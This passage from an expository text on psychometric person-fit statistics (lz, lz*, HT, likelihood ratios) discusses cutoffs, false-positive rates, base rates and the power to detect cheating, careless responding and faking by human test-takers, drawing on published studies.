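where γ is the estimated skewness of the null distribution. Since γ is negative for lz, this moves very low values up. In the six-item example, γ is −1.17 for a score of 3, and a pattern with five Guttman errors moves from −2.86 to −2.16. The 1% cutoff then flags only people with six or more errors, and the false-positive rate drops from 1.6% to 0.5%. No cutoff can produce exactly 1% on such a short test, because there are no patterns in between.

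The adjustment reduces power only slightly in their simulations. They also tried it on a licensing exam with 170 scored items and 1,644 examinees. The testing programme had investigated and identified 48 of these examinees as likely cheats. lz* flagged the same people among the 48 with and without the adjustment, but the adjusted versions flagged fewer of the other examinees. So skewness can affect who is flagged even on a test far longer than most questionnaires.

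### When the item model is wrong

These corrections all assume that the model gives the right probability for each answer. Take a multiple-choice test of 60 Rasch items, ten at each of the six difficulties, and suppose that people who don't know an answer guess correctly one time in five. An analyst who uses the true difficulties but ignores guessing will think that someone with θ = −1 has a 3% chance of passing each of the hardest items, when the real chance is 22%. People at this level will pass far more of these items than the model predicts, and lz* with a cutoff for 5% would flag about two in three of them. At θ = 2, where guessing matters less, it would flag about 9%. The analyst would probably estimate the difficulties from the same data, which would make the hard items look easier than they are and hide part of the problem.

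An average false-positive rate can hide much higher rates at some trait levels. Suppose one in twenty honest people has an extreme trait level. A method that flags 24% of them and 4% of the rest has an overall false-positive rate of 5%. Hong, Monroe and Falk simulated this problem in *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* (2020), generating answers with one item model and analysing them with another. For some combinations of models, false-positive rates were far too high at particular trait levels (θ) even though the overall rate was fairly accurate. People with extreme trait levels were most at risk. The result often matters most for these people, such as the top candidates for a scholarship or the patients with the most severe symptoms.

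Meijer and Tendeiro (2012), in *The Use of the lz and lz\* Person-Fit Statistics*, therefore advise analysts to check that the item model fits before assessing person fit. They regard an appropriate null distribution as only a first step towards practical use. Even with the right kind of model, aberrant respondents in the calibration sample may distort the item parameter estimates.

In the licensing exam data, it is hard to tell a wrong model from real aberrance. Every version of the statistics flagged more than the nominal share of the examinees whom the testing programme did not suspect. Gorney and colleagues take this to mean that some of these examinees were also aberrant, either as undetected cheats or in some other way. That is quite possible, but they treated the programme's Rasch parameters as the true ones, and honest examinees would produce the same excess if the Rasch model described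 the 170 items poorly.

### Cutoffs from simulation or a reference sample

An analyst can also work out the null distribution for the test at hand instead of using the normal curve. *The Many Null Distributions of Person Fit Indices* (Molenaar & Hoijtink, 1990) compares three ways of doing this for the Rasch model. The analyst can treat the estimated θ as the true value, average over an assumed population distribution of θ, or compare each person only with people who have the same total score. Molenaar and Hoijtink recommend the third because the other two create problems of interpretation. When the total score is fixed, the comparison does not depend on θ, as with Anna and Ben. The exact rates for the six-item test come from this kind of comparison.

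With other models, the total score no longer removes θ from the problem, so analysts usually turn to simulation. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* (2023) describes a typical procedure, in which a computer generates 1,000 response patterns from the person's estimated θ and the item parameters, and calculates lz for each. The person's own pattern counts as aberrant at the 5% level if its lz is lower than 95% of the simulated values. In simulated data without any aberrant respondents, this flagged 4.8% of people under both the Rasch model and the 3PL. The program should estimate θ afresh from every simulated pattern. If it uses the θ that generated the patterns, the simulated values will vary more than real ones do, and the test will again flag too few people.

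Simulation can also provide one cutoff for everybody. Braeken and van Laar (2025), in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, used a statistic that compares ordinary and random answering as explanations of a response pattern. They simulated samples without any random responders and set the cutoff at the value that 5% of the simulated people exceeded.

Simulated response patterns come from the analyst's own model. If the model leaves out guessing, the simulated examinees don't guess, and the cutoff will be wrong for real ones. The analyst can avoid this by giving the test to a reference sample of people who have no reason to distort their answers, and setting the cutoff at the value below which only 5% of them fall. Some of them may still be careless, and the sample needs to resemble the people being checked, because false-positive rates vary with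 θ.

The sample must also be large. With 200 people, a 5% cutoff depends on the ten lowest values, and its real false-positive rate could easily be between 2.4% and 8%. A 1% cutoff depends on only the two lowest values, and its real rate could be between about 0.1% and 3%. I would not trust a strict cutoff from a sample that small.

Some researchers use a fixed cutoff. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* (2024), for example, treats an lz* below −1.3 as a sign of aberrant answering. Even if lz* followed a standard normal distribution exactly, nearly 10% of honest respondents would fall below that value. This may be acceptable in a study that, like this one, uses lz* to check whether a suspicious group of respondents fits worse than the rest, but a value below −1.3 would be a poor reason to reject an individual's answers.

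### How many flags are right

Suppose the null distribution is now correct, so that a cutoff for 5% really flags 5% of honest people. The share of flags that are right, the positive predictive value, still depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of respondents who are aberrant:

positive predictive value = (power × base rate) / (power × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

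Take a statistic with a power of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and give the test to 1,000 people.

| | 10% aberrant | 1% aberrant |
|---|---|---|
| Aberrant people flagged | 50 of 100 | 5 of 10 |
| Honest people flagged | 45 of 900 | about 50 of 990 |
| Flags that are right | 53% | 9% |

The statistic is equally good in both columns, but in the second it flags about ten honest people for every aberrant one.

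The calculation is simpler with odds. Braeken and van Laar take the odds that a person is aberrant before seeing the response pattern, and multiply them by how many times more probable the pattern is if the person is aberrant than if they are not. This gives the odds after seeing the pattern. For a flag, the multiplier is the power divided by the false-positive rate, here 50% / 5% = 10. Odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99.

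Base rates differ greatly between settings. For low-stakes questionnaires, Braeken and van Laar consider rates of 10% and 20% random responders consistent with earlier estimates. At 20%, 71% of the flags in the example would be correct. On the licensing exam, the 48 suspected cheats were 2.9% of the examinees. A statistic with the same power and false-positive rate as in the example would flag 24 of the suspected cheats and about 80 other examinees, so fewer than one in four flags would be correct.

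It therefore helps to compare the number of flags with the number expected by chance. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* also analyses the answers of 1,000 people to a 26-item Dutch intelligence test. At the 5% level, lz flagged 55 of them, but it would flag about 50 if nobody were aberrant. At the 1% level, it flagged 20, compared with about 10 expected by chance. The result at the stricter cutoff gives some reason to think that a few people answered aberrantly, but it doesn't show which of the 20 they were. The same study advises considering other evidence, such as classroom performance, before judging an examinee.

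A low base rate calls for a stricter cutoff. If 1% of people are aberrant and power stays at 50%, most flags will be right only if the false-positive rate is below about 0.5%. A stricter cutoff usually lowers power too, so the rate must be lower still. The normal curve is also least reliable at strict cutoffs. On the six-item test, a normal cutoff for 0.5% would flag 1.6% of honest people with a score of 3, and only about a quarter of the flags would be right, even with a power of 50%. Corrections for skewness and the mean therefore matter most when an accusation is serious and cheating is rare.

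For these reasons, specialists in test fraud don't want to decide a case on a person-fit statistic alone. Sinharay recommends combining it with other information, such as seating charts, video surveillance or follow-up interviews, and notes that a false alarm in a fraud investigation can have severe consequences. Other evidence can also help explain why a response pattern is unusual, which no cutoff can do. For example, an interview might reveal that an examinee skipped a line on the answer sheet.

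Outside evidence can change the odds a great deal. Suppose 1% of examinees copy, and a flag has raised the odds that one of them copied to 10 to 99. The seating chart then shows that she sat beside someone with the same unusual wrong answers. If such a match is 50 times as likely for a copier as for an honest examinee, the odds rise to about 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. Multiplying the odds by 50 is valid only if the new evidence is independent of the flag among copiers and among honest examinees. A second person-fit statistic isn't independent of the flag, because it comes from the same answers. Ben's lz, outfit and infit are all extreme because of the same three failures and three passes.

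## Which kinds of misfit are detected, and how often

The power of 50% in the base-rate example was only an assumption. Actual power can lie anywhere between the false-positive rate and nearly 100%.

### What limits power

The baseline example is a test of 24 Rasch items, with four at each of six difficulties from −2.5 to 2.5. With a cutoff of −1.645, lz detects about 73% of people of average ability who answer half of the items by tossing a coin. The table changes one feature of this example at a time.

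| Change | Power of lz |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| 60 items instead of 24 | 95% |
| A quarter of the items answered at random instead of half | 37% |
| Discrimination of 2 instead of 1 | 98% |
| Discrimination of 0.5 instead of 1 | 31% |
| Difficulties from −0.5 to 0.5 | 11% |

Longer tests help because the surprise from random answers grows in proportion to the number of items, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. Discrimination and spread matter because items that a person has about an even chance of passing provide little information for lz. On the test with the narrow range of difficulties, an honest average person's answers already look almost random, so lz does little better than flagging people at random.

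Which distortions can be detected depends on the person's trait level. Copying can't be detected on an item that the copier would have passed anyway, and deliberately failing an easy item is unusual only for someone able enough to pass it.

Detection also depends on the kind of aberrance, and statistics differ in which kinds they detect. Winsteps' *Dichotomous mean-square fit statistics*, a manual page for a Rasch program, gives examples on sixteen items in order of difficulty. A person whose only slip is on the easiest item has an outfit of 3.8 but an infit of 1.0, the expected value. Someone who alternates between right and wrong for most of the test has an outfit of 4.0 and an infit of 2.3. A third person passes the first four items, fails the next four, passes the four after that and fails the rest, which the manual interprets as special knowledge. Outfit does not reveal this pattern,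 since its value is 0.9, while infit is 1.3.

Finally, power depends on the other people in the sample if the analyst estimates the item parameters from their answers. *A Comparison of Classical and Modern Measures of Internal Consistency* reports simulations in which anyone with a fit value above 1.3 counted as a random responder. When half the sample answered a tenth of the items at random, infit caught 13% of these people and outfit caught 30%. Both caught almost all of them when a tenth of the sample answered half the items at random. The share of random responders and the number of random answers per person both changed, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

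Meijer, Molenaar and Sijtsma found in *Influence of Test and Person Characteristics on Nonparametric Appropriateness Measurement* that detection improved with more reliable items and longer tests. It also improved when the group contained more aberrant people. This can happen if researchers flag as many respondents as they know to be aberrant, because the cutoff then becomes more lenient as that number grows. If they fix the false-positive rate instead, aberrant respondents in the sample usually lower power.

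### The best possible test for a stated kind of misfit

How much of a statistic's failure is its own fault, and how much is due to the answers containing too little information? In 1984 Levine and Drasgow introduced a way to find out. The analyst writes down a model of the aberrant behaviour as well as the model of normal answering, and compares the probability of the observed pattern u under each:

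LR(u) = P_aberrant(u) / P_normal(u).

Since θ is unknown, each probability is an average over the population. For normal answering it is

P_normal(u) = ∫ Π P^X (1 − P)^(1 − X) f(θ) dθ,

where f(θ) is the distribution of the trait. A high ratio means that the aberrant model explains the pattern better.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a response pattern among aberrant people divided by its probability among honest people. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about statistical tests, no other statistic computed from the same answers can detect more aberrant people at the same false-positive rate. Flagging a pattern adds its probability among honest people to the false-positive rate, and its probability among aberrant people to the power, which is the share of aberrant people detected. Flagging the patterns with the highest ratios first therefore gives the most power for a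 given false-positive rate.

The six-item Rasch test shows how this differs from lz. To avoid averaging over θ, suppose the analyst knows that θ = 0. A cheat copies the right answer to one item, with each of the six equally likely to be copied. If the copied item is item 5, a pass there is certain, so the factor P for that item drops out of the pattern's probability. If the person failed item 5, they can't have copied it. Each item therefore contributes 1/P if passed and 0 if failed, and the likelihood ratio is the average of these six values.

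| Items passed | lz | Ratio for copying one item | Ratio for random answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (Anna) | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 1, 3, 5 | −1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1, 2, 6 | −1.3 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 4, 5, 6 (Ben) | −6.0 | 3.6 | about 570 |

The two middle patterns have the same lz, but the one with a single success on the hardest item is nearly twice as good a sign of copying. Ben's lz of −6.0 is strong evidence against the normal model but quite weak evidence that he copied. His ratio for copying is only a little higher than that of the person who passed items 1, 2 and 6, because one copied answer would not explain why Ben failed the three easiest items.

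In the last column, the person tosses a coin for every item, so all 64 patterns are equally probable and the numerator of the ratio is always 1/64. The ratio is therefore high exactly when the pattern's probability under the normal model is low. This means the best possible test for purely random answers uses only the pattern's likelihood under that model, which is also the basis of lz. The match isn't perfect, because lz standardizes the log-likelihood at the person's estimated θ instead of averaging over the population. On a multiple-choice test with a one-in-four chance of guessing right, the numerator also varies, but only with the total score. Still, random answering is the kind of misfit for which lz has the best theoretical justification.

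For other kinds of misfit, the standardized log-likelihood can fall well short of the optimal ratio. Drasgow and Levine (1986), in *Optimal detection of certain forms of inappropriate test scores*, compared two versions of it with the optimal ratio on a long test. At low false-positive rates, one version detected about 65% as many cheats as the optimal ratio. If the optimal ratio caught 60% of the cheats, this version would catch about 39%.

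Both versions of lz were far from optimal at detecting spuriously low scores, such as those of people with reading problems or a bad test-taking strategy. This is the more worrying result for anyone who hopes to detect underperformance with lz, because people who fail items deliberately also get spuriously low scores. A better statistic could detect more of these scores from the same answers.

### Copied answers on a military entrance test

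Drasgow, Levine and colleagues (1990), in *Evaluation of Optimal Appropriateness Measurement for Use in Practical Settings*, applied the method to the aptitude test for recruits to the American armed forces. About 2.5 million people took it each year, and some recruits with high enough scores received substantial bonuses, so applicants had a good reason to cheat.

They simulated examinees on a verbal test of 50 items and a quantitative test of 54. To imitate cheating, they replaced the answers to 5, 10 or 15 randomly chosen items on each test with correct ones, even if the examinee's answer was already correct. They kept only the cheaters whose total score fell within a narrow band and compared them with honest examinees in the same band. Since everyone in a band had nearly the same score, only the pattern of answers could distinguish the cheaters. The table shows power at a false-positive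 rate of 5%, using both tests together and scoring answers as right or wrong.

| Items copied on each test | 20th–24th percentile, optimal ratio | 20th–24th percentile, lz | 50th–54th percentile, optimal ratio | 50th–54th percentile, lz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| 10 | 60% | 51% | 35% | 24% |
| 15 | – | – | 62% | 44% |

The lower band has no figures for 15 items because so many free points lifted the cheats above it.

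Copying is nearly undetectable by any method when an examinee copies only five items on a test, because a copied answer looks the same as a lucky guess and most honest examinees make a few lucky guesses. Cheats with average scores are harder to detect than cheats with low scores, because they would have answered more of the copied items correctly anyway. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which would be more suitable for an accusation, the optimal ratio detects 36% of the average-scoring cheats who copied 15 items, and lz detects 23%, which is again close to 65% of the optimum.

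The ceiling holds only for the information used in the ratio. When Drasgow and colleagues also used which wrong options each examinee chose, the power to detect copying on 15 items rose from 62% to 70%. Power would rise further if the testing programme knew that some items were new and couldn't have leaked, because it could then treat correct answers to those items as honest.

Power was generally lower when Drasgow and colleagues altered real answer sheets instead of simulated ones. With 10 copied items in the lower band, the optimal ratio caught 58% and lz 45%, though these samples were small. In the analysis that used the chosen options, keeping the false-positive rate at 5% required a likelihood-ratio cutoff of 5.36 for the real honest group, compared with 2.10 for simulated honest examinees. The researchers suggest that some of the real examinees may have been coached, but an imperfect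 item model could also have raised the cutoff.

An analyst never knows exactly how people cheat, but the optimal ratio was fairly robust to this uncertainty. Its power fell little when the assumed number of copied items was wrong, or when the analysis used estimated item curves or the wrong ability distribution. Power fell substantially when the test measured two traits with a correlation of 0.70 and the analysis treated them as one. That error is easy to make with a broad test, and it also affects lz.

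### Is one statistic best overall?

Most analysts want a statistic that detects all kinds of aberrance reasonably well, because they aren't looking for one kind in particular. In the best-known search for such a statistic, Karabatsos (2003) compared 36 person-fit statistics. He simulated 60 cases, which combined five kinds of aberrance (cheating, lucky guessing, carelessness, random answering and "creative" answering by able people who misread easy items) with three test lengths and four proportions of aberrant examinees. The group-based statistic HT performed best, and Linacre quotes Karabatsos's conclusion that a cutoff of 0.22 identifies aberrant examinees best.

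Other simulations give partly similar results. *Adjusted Rasch person-fit statistics* compares HT with a version of the standardized log-likelihood, a statistic based on squared residuals, and improved versions of both. HT detected substantially more aberrant patterns than the others on tests of 20 and 30 items, but not on tests of 10.

Surprisingly, HT ignores the model but outperforms statistics that use it, even when the data come from that model. Ferrando, Vigil-Colet and Lorenzo-Seva (2016), in *Practical Person-Fit Assessment with the Linear FA Model*, offer two explanations. Aberrant respondents distort the estimated item parameters and, as in Ben's case, their own estimated θ. HT doesn't need θ. These problems come from estimation, so they should shrink if the analyst has a long test and good item parameters from an earlier sample.

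The ranking itself is also open to doubt. Sinharay (2017) reexamined the 60 cases in *Are the Nonparametric Person-Fit Statistics More Powerful Than Their Parametric Counterparts?* Karabatsos had summarized performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots power against the false-positive rate for every possible cutoff. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen aberrant person has a more suspicious value than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The code that accompanies Sinharay's article, Educational Testing Service's *Person_fit_analysis* (2017), calculates the area for each case separately and then combines the 60 results as if they came from separate studies. Its documentation describes Karabatsos's calculation of the overall area as inappropriate.

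An overall area under the ROC curve, even if correct, describes only one mixture of cases. The likelihood ratios for copying and for random answering rank the same response patterns differently, so no single statistic can be best at detecting both. Adding more cases of cheating to the simulation, or dropping the creative answers, may therefore change which statistics rank highest. *A systematic review of the methodology for person fit research* (Rupp, 2013) examined how far the results of such simulations generalize, given their designs. Ferrando and colleagues cite Rupp's advice that simulated misbehaviour should resemble what people really do.

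The cutoff of 0.22 generalizes to other data sets even less well than the ranking does. On a six-item test with difficulties from −0.5 to 0.5, Anna's perfectly ordered pattern has an HT of only 0.21 in a group of average people, so the cutoff would flag everyone in that group with her score. Linacre sensibly suggests running a small simulation to find the right cutoff for each data set.

### Careless answers from real people

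Simulated careless respondents usually answer at random, but real ones may not. *Careless responding detection revisited* (2024) cites earlier experimental work by Niessen and colleagues, in which detection rates were markedly lower for careless answers from humans than for random answers generated by computer. The 2024 study tests 14 indices on people instructed to answer carelessly.

In the first experiment, 357 conscripts watched a five-minute video of an actor playing a candidate for promotion and rated his personality on 60 items. One group answered carefully, one carelessly only in the last third of the questionnaire, and one carelessly throughout. The researchers told the careless groups to finish as quickly as possible without being caught. A second experiment repeated this with 341 other conscripts and a questionnaire in which all items on a scale were worded in the same direction.

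In a later experiment, 481 online workers described their own personality twice. Everyone answered honestly the first time. The second time, the researchers told some of them to make no effort on either all the items or the last third, and assured them that there was no penalty. The researchers then compared the careless answers with the same people's honest ones.

The table shows areas under the ROC curve. "Agreement of halves" measures how closely a person's scores on the two halves of each scale match. "Bogus items" are statements such as "I have never brushed my teeth". The conscripts saw three of them and the online workers saw eight.

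| | Conscripts 1, last third | Conscripts 1, all items | Conscripts 2, last third | Conscripts 2, all items | Online, last third | Online, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lz | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Normed Guttman errors | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| HT | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Agreement of halves | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
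| Time per item | 0.68 | 0.87 | chance | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Bogus items | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Person-fit statistics can detect people who respond carelessly throughout, but they are seldom the best choice for this. Response time detects these people much better than lz does. This doesn't contradict the Neyman-Pearson lemma, because the lemma compares tests that use the same data, and response times are not part of the answers.

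Surprisingly, lz was better at detecting conscripts who were careless on a third of the items than conscripts who were careless on all of them. If careless people answered at random, it would be the other way round. The reliability of the scales suggests an explanation. Coefficient alpha is high if people's answers to the items on a scale agree with each other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For the negative emotionality scale in the first experiment, alpha was 0.80 among careful conscripts, 0.51 among those who became careless, and 0.71 among those who were careless throughout. The last group was clearly not answering at random. Perhaps they skimmed the items, or answered from a rough impression of the candidate. For the online workers, the corresponding alphas were 0.77 for those who became careless and 0.27 for those who were careless throughout, and lz was better at detecting the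 second group.

lz seems to detect careless people to the extent that their answers are disordered. The conscripts had been asked to avoid detection and the online workers hadn't, which may be why the conscripts' careless answers were more consistent. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as whom the participants were describing, so this is only a plausible explanation. It doesn't explain why the Guttman count, which also measures disorder, did so much better than lz at detecting online workers who became careless late.

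Combining indices improves detection. At a false-positive rate of 5%, all the effective indices together found 69% of the late-careless and 73% of the fully careless conscripts in the first experiment, compared with 35% and 47% for the bogus items. In the second experiment, the combination found 51% and 72%. It found every careless online worker, but the researchers appear to have fitted the combination to the same answers they then classified. A combination of a dozen indices can closely fit chance patterns in a few hundred records, so it will probably perform worse in a new sample.

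### When careless people distort the item parameters

The researchers in these experiments knew who had been careful, but an analyst with an ordinary data set doesn't and has to estimate the item parameters from everybody's responses. *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) cites simulations in which the power of lz* fell from 0.96 to 0.76 as the share of people making no effort rose from 10% to 30%. Their guesses made the estimates of item discrimination and difficulty less accurate, so everyone's lz* was calculated from the wrong item response curves.

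The remedy first uses K-means, a clustering algorithm, to divide respondents into two groups by their answers and response times. The analyst treats the slower group as making an effort and estimates the item parameters from that group alone. The analyst then uses these parameters to compute lz* for each person in the faster group, and moves anyone above −1.645 into the effortful group.

The simulations used samples of 500 to 2,000 people and tests of 15 to 50 items. Either 20% or 40% of the people were rapid guessers, who guessed on up to a quarter of the items in some conditions and on half to three quarters in others. The clustering alone identified fewer than half of the people who were making an effort, but the item parameters it produced were useful when guessing was heavy. The two-step method produced a clearly purer effortful group than plain lz* only when 40% of the people guessed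 and they guessed on most items. Otherwise the two methods did about equally well. Both kept at least 96% of the effortful respondents.

Chen and colleagues also analysed a 50-item science test that an American university gave its students and that did not affect their grades. Of 1,532 students, 996 had complete records. The two-step method classed more of the accurate but slow students as effortful than lz* did, a result they consider more reasonable. Nobody knows which students really made an effort, and the result's agreement with response time is unsurprising because the first step sorts people partly by response time.

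*An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* deals with the distortion of θ instead, re-estimating θ in several rounds to make lz more accurate. Both methods address the problems that Ferrando and colleagues describe, but neither helps if careless answers aren't disordered.

### One answer throughout

Some careless responders give the same answer to every item. Whether lz detects them depends mainly on how the items are worded. If half the items on a sociability scale describe shy people, someone who answers "agree" to every item contradicts themselves, and the pattern fits poorly. If all the items describe sociable people, the estimate of θ moves to a level at which "agree" is a likely answer, and the pattern fits well.

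Always ticking the middle option is even less likely to be flagged, because reversing an item doesn't change the middle option's position. Ticking it on 60 items like the one in the earlier rating-scale example, where an honest person chooses it 40% of the time, gives an lz of about +8.3. A cutoff for low lz values will miss this pattern, even though the probability that an honest person would produce it is only about one in 10^24. A second cutoff for high lz values would detect it, as would a likelihood ratio against a model in which the person always ticks the same box.

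One simpler index of carelessness is the longest run of identical answers. In the first experiment, it had an area of 0.64 for conscripts who were careless throughout and was no better than chance for those who became careless late. With items that all pointed the same way, it failed for both groups. Apparently few of the conscripts were careless in such an obvious way, which is understandable because they were trying not to be caught. *Comparing Person-Fit and Traditional Indices Across Careless Response Patterns in Surveys* treats random and overconsistent answers as separate problems, and notes that researchers typically use several indices because carelessness takes more than one form.

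## Why consistent faking can fit the model

Careless answers are detectable to the extent that they are disordered, but a faker's answers may be as orderly as an honest person's. *Detecting and Explaining Person Misfit in Non-Cognitive Measurement* (Conijn, 2013) gives two examples of aberrant behaviour that may fit the model well: an applicant who consistently pretends to be extraverted, and a student who copies every answer on a mathematics test from a better neighbour.

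### The uniform shift

Suppose Dora has an average level of conscientiousness, θ = 0, and wants a job. She imagines someone with θ = 1 and answers every item as that person would. In general, a faker who shifts every item by δ endorses each one with probability P(θ + δ). By local independence, the probability of the whole pattern is

Π P(θ + δ)^X (1 − P(θ + δ))^(1 − X).

An honest person whose trait level is θ + δ produces the same pattern with the same probability. This holds for every pattern, so any number calculated from the answers has the same distribution for both people. The chance of flagging Dora therefore equals the chance of flagging an honest person with θ = 1, whichever statistic and cutoff the analyst uses. If the false-positive rate is 5% at every trait level, the power is also 5%, and a longer test doesn't raise it.

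Faking can even make a flag less likely. On the long Rasch test in the section on false alarms, uncorrected lz flagged 5.0% of honest people with θ = 0 but only 2.6% of those with θ = 2. A person with θ = 0 who answers like someone with θ = 2 would therefore roughly halve their chance of being flagged.

The likelihood ratio, the best possible test for a stated kind of misfit, shows what information is left. If f is the distribution of the trait among honest people and everyone in the aberrant group shifts by δ, the ratio is

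LR(u) = ∫ P(u | t) f(t − δ) dt / ∫ P(u | t) f(t) dt,

where P(u | t) is the ordinary probability of pattern u at trait level t. The two integrals contain the same pattern probabilities and differ only in how they weight the trait levels. Under the Rasch model, the ratio then depends on the total score alone. Anna and Ben each passed three items, so they get the same ratio, even though Anna's pattern is about 8,100 times as likely as Ben's.

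The best way to detect uniform faking is thus a cutoff on the score. If the test measured θ perfectly and θ were normally distributed, flagging everyone above the 95th percentile of honest applicants would catch 13% of fakers who shift upward by 0.5 standard deviations and 26% of those who shift by 1. The honest applicants it flagged would be the most conscientious 5%, whom the employer presumably wants to hire.

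### What selective faking leaves behind

Inconsistency can reveal a faker only if they shift their answers more on some items than on others. Suppose Dora answers a share p of the items as if her θ were δ higher, and answers the rest honestly. Her estimated θ rises by about pδ. She then answers the faked items like someone (1 − p)δ above her estimate, and the honest items like someone pδ below it. If she fakes every item, p = 1, so the first gap is zero and there are no honest items to show the second.

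The strength of the evidence follows from these gaps. Take n Rasch items with a discrimination of 1, and let v be the average of P(1 − P). If the faked items are about as difficult as the others, the difference between Dora's results on the two sets is about

δ √(n v p(1 − p))

standard deviations above what the model predicts. The product p(1 − p) is largest when she fakes half the items, and zero when she fakes none or all of them. If she shifts both sets, but by different amounts, δ is the difference between the two shifts.

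The table applies this to the 24-item test from the previous section, on which Dora fakes twelve items. The figures are approximate powers at a cutoff set for a 5% false-positive rate.

| Shift δ on the faked items | lz, faked items spread over all difficulties | lz, faked items are the twelve hardest | Comparison of the two sets, items spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 26% | 24% |
| 2 | 12% | 54% | 57% |

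An analyst who knows which items people fake can compare answers on those items with answers on the rest, but lz doesn't use this information. It responds to unexpected answers on easy and hard items, so it detects faking well only if the faked items are the hard ones. If Dora faked the twelve easiest items instead, her pattern would become more orderly than an honest one, and lz would rarely flag her.

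### Recruits who faked on instruction

Zickar and Drasgow tested this approach on real people's responses to the US Army's Assessment of Background and Life Experiences, a personality inventory that the army hoped would predict which recruits would leave early. They used six of its scales, each with 16 to 21 items, and scored an item as 1 if the respondent chose the option that most strongly indicated the trait.

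In the army's experiment, 324 people were told to answer honestly and 550 to present themselves in a good light. Another 550 got the second instruction plus coaching, which consisted of feedback on three practice items. All of them knew that their answers would not affect their careers. The coached group scored about one standard deviation above the honest group, and the uncoached fakers scored about half a standard deviation above it.

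In the aberrant model, fakers answer fakeable items as if their θ were 0.5 higher and all other items with their true θ. To find the fakeable items, Zickar and Drasgow compared 32 honest respondents with 55 coached ones and chose the items whose means differed significantly. On average, 41% of a scale's items met this criterion (range 15% to 62%). They left these 87 people out of the main analysis. The item parameters came from 3,000 of the 48,725 new soldiers who had taken the inventory with no personnel decision at stake.

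The index was the likelihood ratio for this faking model, and a second version combined two scales. The comparison measure was the inventory's own social desirability scale, which has thirteen items with one conspicuously flattering answer each. The table gives the average share of fakers that each measure detected.

| | Coached, two-scale index | Coached, desirability scale | Uncoached, two-scale index | Uncoached, desirability scale |
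|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate 5% | 53% | 62% | 26% | 28% |
| False-positive rate 0.5% | 30% | 14% | 9% | 1% |

The desirability scale did slightly better at the lenient cutoff, and the two-scale index did much better at the strict one. For coached fakers, the index did better at a false-positive rate of 1% but worse at 2%. Zickar and Drasgow concluded that both methods were too weak for most operational uses, but they thought the index was worth considering where a false accusation would be very harmful.

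However, the main analysis included only 291 honest respondents, so a false-positive rate of 0.5% at the strict cutoff corresponds to one or two people. The true rate at that cutoff could well be above 1%, and replacing a few honest respondents might have changed the comparison considerably. The 5% figures are more trustworthy because they are based on about fifteen people.

The index succeeds partly because a high score raises the likelihood ratio, whether or not the responses are inconsistent. As a rough estimate, if scores are normal and two scales correlate at 0.52, the median for the six scales, a cutoff on their sum would catch about 31% of people whose scores have risen by one standard deviation on each scale, and 14% of those whose scores have risen by half as much. The index caught 53% and 26%, so comparing fakeable items with other items probably improved detection too.

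The results for separate scales also broadly agree with the formula for selective faking. Detection was best on the work orientation and energy scales, and poor on the two scales with the lowest shares of fakeable items. One of these, nondelinquency, had only three fakeable items out of twenty. With a shift of 1, the formula gives a power of about 15% for such a scale, compared with 22% if half its items were fakeable. Zickar and Drasgow also concluded that too many fakeable items make fakers hard to distinguish from honest high scorers.

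Modelling the shift differently did little to improve detection. Assuming shifts of 0.25 or 1.0 instead of 0.5 gave virtually identical results, and models that used all three answer options rarely changed a detection rate by more than five percentage points. The items had lower discriminations than those in most simulations, which Zickar and Drasgow give as one reason for the low power.

Some people ignore instructions to fake. Guenole, Brown and Lim gave 516 people a questionnaire on desirable responding twice, asking them to be honest once and to fake once. A statistical method classed about a third of them as "non-compliers". If a third of the coached recruits had also ignored their instructions, and the index flagged them as rarely as it flagged honest people, a hit rate of 53% would mean that it caught 77% of those who faked. For uncoached fakers, the figure would be a little over a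 third.

Real applicants seem to resemble the uncoached group more. *Item and Person Characteristics as Predictors of Faking* (Day, 2008) cites a meta-analysis by Birkeland and colleagues in which applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than people already in the job. The applicants distorted their scores less than people instructed to fake. Studies also disagree about how many applicants fake. Zickar and Drasgow cite an army study that found similar scores among applicants and people with no motive to distort. They also cite a study of civilian applicants in which almost half claimed experience of imaginary tasks such as "matrixing solvency files".

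If 20% of applicants faked like the uncoached group, 57% of those flagged by the index at the 5% cutoff would be fakers, and the index would miss three in four fakers. At the 0.5% cutoff, about 82% of those flagged would be fakers if the false-positive rate really were 0.5%, but the index would miss more than nine in ten fakers.

### How uniform real faking is

Zickar and Robie's (1999) *Modeling faking good on personality items* examined whether faking changes how items function. Military recruits answered honestly, faked, or faked after coaching, and a graded response model was fitted to three personality scales. Faking greatly raised the estimated trait levels, but few items functioned differently between the conditions. For most items, a faker was therefore about as likely to choose a given answer as an honest person whose θ matched the faker's inflated θ, as the uniform-shift model predicts.

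The earlier finding that only 41% of items were fakeable may not conflict with this, because it came from only 87 people. In a comparison that small, an item whose mean rose by 0.4 standard deviations would have reached significance less than half the time. The means of some items that Zickar and Drasgow treated as honest probably rose too, which would have reduced the contrast their index relied on.

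Items can function similarly in two groups even if individual fakers don't shift all items equally. If each faker distorted a different half of the items, the differences would largely average out and the group's item curves would only become somewhat flatter, though individual response patterns could still be inconsistent.

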